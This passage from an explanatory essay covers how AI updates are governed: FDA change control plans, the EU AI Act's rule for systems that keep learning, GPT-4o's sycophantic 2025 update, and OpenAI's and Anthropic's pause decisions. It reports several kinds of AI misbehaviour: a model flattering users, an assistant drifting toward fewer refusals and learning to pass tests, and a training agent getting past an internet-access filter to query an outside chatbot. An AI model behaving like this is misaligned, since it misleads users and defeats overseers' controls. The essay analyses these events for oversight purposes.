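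FDA therefore approves the rule, and the maker applies it. If the maker releases an update that missed its pass mark, the law generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. These penalties deter the maker from bypassing the check, but they apply only after the release. A server that loads only signed files makes the check much harder to bypass.

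FDA's decision about the plan is fail-closed. A maker can establish a plan only through a type of application that ends in an explicit authorisation, so FDA's silence never counts as approval. FDA does not give missed updates similar scrutiny. A maker that never carries out a planned improvement has not departed from its plan, even if the delay harms patients.

The law also guards against bio-creep between products. Makers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version of the older one that FDA reviewed, without any changes made under the plan. A changed version can serve as the reference only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

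### What two authorised plans allow

Fibresolve is AI software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on test data from patients who did not appear in the training data. The developers also checked that its performance in patient subgroups was not worse than the previous version's by more than an accepted margin.

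The fixed targets keep overall performance from falling below the level FDA first accepted, no matter how many updates follow. Subgroup performance can still decline gradually through bio-creep, because each update changes the reference used for comparison.

A plan can also leave the model unchanged. ArteraAI Breast estimates the risk that a patient's breast cancer will spread from tissue images and a few facts about the patient. FDA (2026) received the application in December 2025 and cleared the device, with its plan, on 4 May 2026. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the algorithm as locked, meaning it doesn't learn in use. The plan covers only additional slide scanners and file formats, which are harness changes. Each new scanner must undergo the same validation as one of the original scanners, and the maker must check that adding it doesn't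 affect the others. Without the plan, each addition could require another application, and the first one took more than four months.

Few makers took up this option at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found documented plans for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024.

FDA is now considering a more permissive approach for some products. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, whose makers may change the model, its prompts or its safety filters after release (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Like rollback, monitoring would work less well for a missed diagnosis, which may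 not be discovered for years, than for faults that doctors notice quickly.

### The AI Act's rule for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, goes on the market. The provider or an outside body does the assessment, depending on the system. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026, *Update Opacity*).

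For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) makes an exception similar to FDA's plan. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider defined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool documents that it will retrain the tool every month and keep the gap in error rates between men and women below 2 points. A retrained version that stays within this limit needs no new assessment. The tool would probably need one if the maker also taught it to judge video interviews.

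The exception could be narrow or very wide. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define future changes. If "monthly retraining on new data" were precise enough, a provider could exempt almost any new weights without committing to a test.

The AI Act and the US rules also differ when nobody knows what an unplanned change will do. In the United States, a maker generally has to apply if a change *could* significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a serious doubt is enough. Under the AI Act, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the change *affects* compliance or the system's purpose. A provider with no evidence of an effect might conclude that it doesn't need a new assessment, which would make the rule fail-open in that case. Regulators and courts may interpret the rule more strictly.

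They have had little occasion to do so, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet and Article 43(4) has little practical effect until they do. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts.

A permitted update can still cause problems for users. Ferrario and Hatherley describe users who have learned when to trust a system's output and don't know that an update has changed it. Reporting every change would overwhelm these users, so the researchers propose telling each group only about changes large enough to matter to its work. The FDA recommends that a device's label say that the device has a plan for updates and that they may change its performance.

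### Testing a version that soon disappears

Ordinary safety testing depends on people using the same version that was tested. The mail provider's filter changes every night, so an inspector who tests it once a year examines one version out of 365. If the filter learned from each message as it arrived, there might be thousands of versions a day.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) shows how such a system could become less safe without an attack. A hypothetical coding assistant learns from its users' reactions. It refuses a request to exploit a software flaw, and the user replies that she is a security professional. Many users who say this are telling the truth, and they are more satisfied when the assistant then helps. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less often, so the original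 test report, which lists it as refusing, is no longer accurate.

Continuous testing may not solve the problem, because an assistant that also learns from the test conversations may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The Oxford post suggests limiting how far a system can move from the version that evaluators tested before it must be tested again. As with the ball verifier, such a limit guarantees safety only if someone knows how much behaviour can change within it. The post also suggests logging what the system learns and keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that learn. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

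A change control plan deals with part of the problem by requiring every later version to pass the agreed tests. This testing is practical for a model that its maker retrains monthly, but much harder for one that changes with every conversation.

When the post appeared in January 2026, leading chatbots did not change their weights in this way. Their developers trained and tested each new version before releasing it. The post excludes stored memories because an operator can delete a harmful document. But testing a model with an empty memory doesn't show how an assistant will behave after six months of taking notes.

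### How GPT-4o's flattery got through

A developer can also test the exact version it releases and still miss the harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review.

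The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | Supported release |
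| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | Supported release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI released the model anyway |
| Deployment test for sycophancy | No such test existed | None |

The user trial was poorly suited to detecting this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had trained the model on. People often like flattery, so a larger trial would probably have made the result look more convincing.

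OpenAI's gate required the candidate to pass some tests, but it failed open on sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no deployment test measured it, so the missing result could not block the release. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The experts' doubts came closest to an objection, but OpenAI weighed them against the good scores and decided that they did not outweigh them. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

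By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made GPT‑4o's sycophancy clear to OpenAI. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

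OpenAI then announced that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial had gone well. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned an early trial for users who opted in to give direct feedback.

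OpenAI did not specify in the announcement how much doubt is enough to block an update. Suppose each of ten testers independently has a 5% chance of feeling uneasy about a good update. If any one tester could veto an update, OpenAI would block about 40% of its good updates. If a veto required a majority, a fault that only two testers noticed would get through. OpenAI promised to weigh such judgements alongside the measurements, which leaves the decision with the company.

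### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. It did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The earlier GPT-6 Astra remained the released version.

A check at release comes too late for a model that can do harm during training. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with testing and use that involved tools. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This is a fail-closed rule for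 training, although OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

That month, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This rule would be fail-closed because a run without a safety case would stop.

Part of that argument would have to cover abilities the model doesn't have yet. A case that covers only the next stage of training would depend less on forecasts, but someone would have to review a new case before each stage while expensive computers sat idle. Reviewers who worked for the developer would also be under pressure to let the run continue.

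### When Anthropic would pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed it to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had eased the restriction to avoid slowing development.

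A serious argument for this change is that if Anthropic stops while a competitor with weaker safeguards continues, a dangerous model may appear anyway, and Anthropic will have less influence over how other companies build their models.

But a competitor's progress doesn't affect whether Anthropic's safeguards work. The new condition also removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to skimp on safeguards. If every developer adopted the same condition and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, however poor their safeguards were. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

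In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The policy change earlier that year had left the company free to make such decisions case by case.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and ANI reported that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. On 29 September, both companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that gives its auditor no evidence would violate it without breaking the law.
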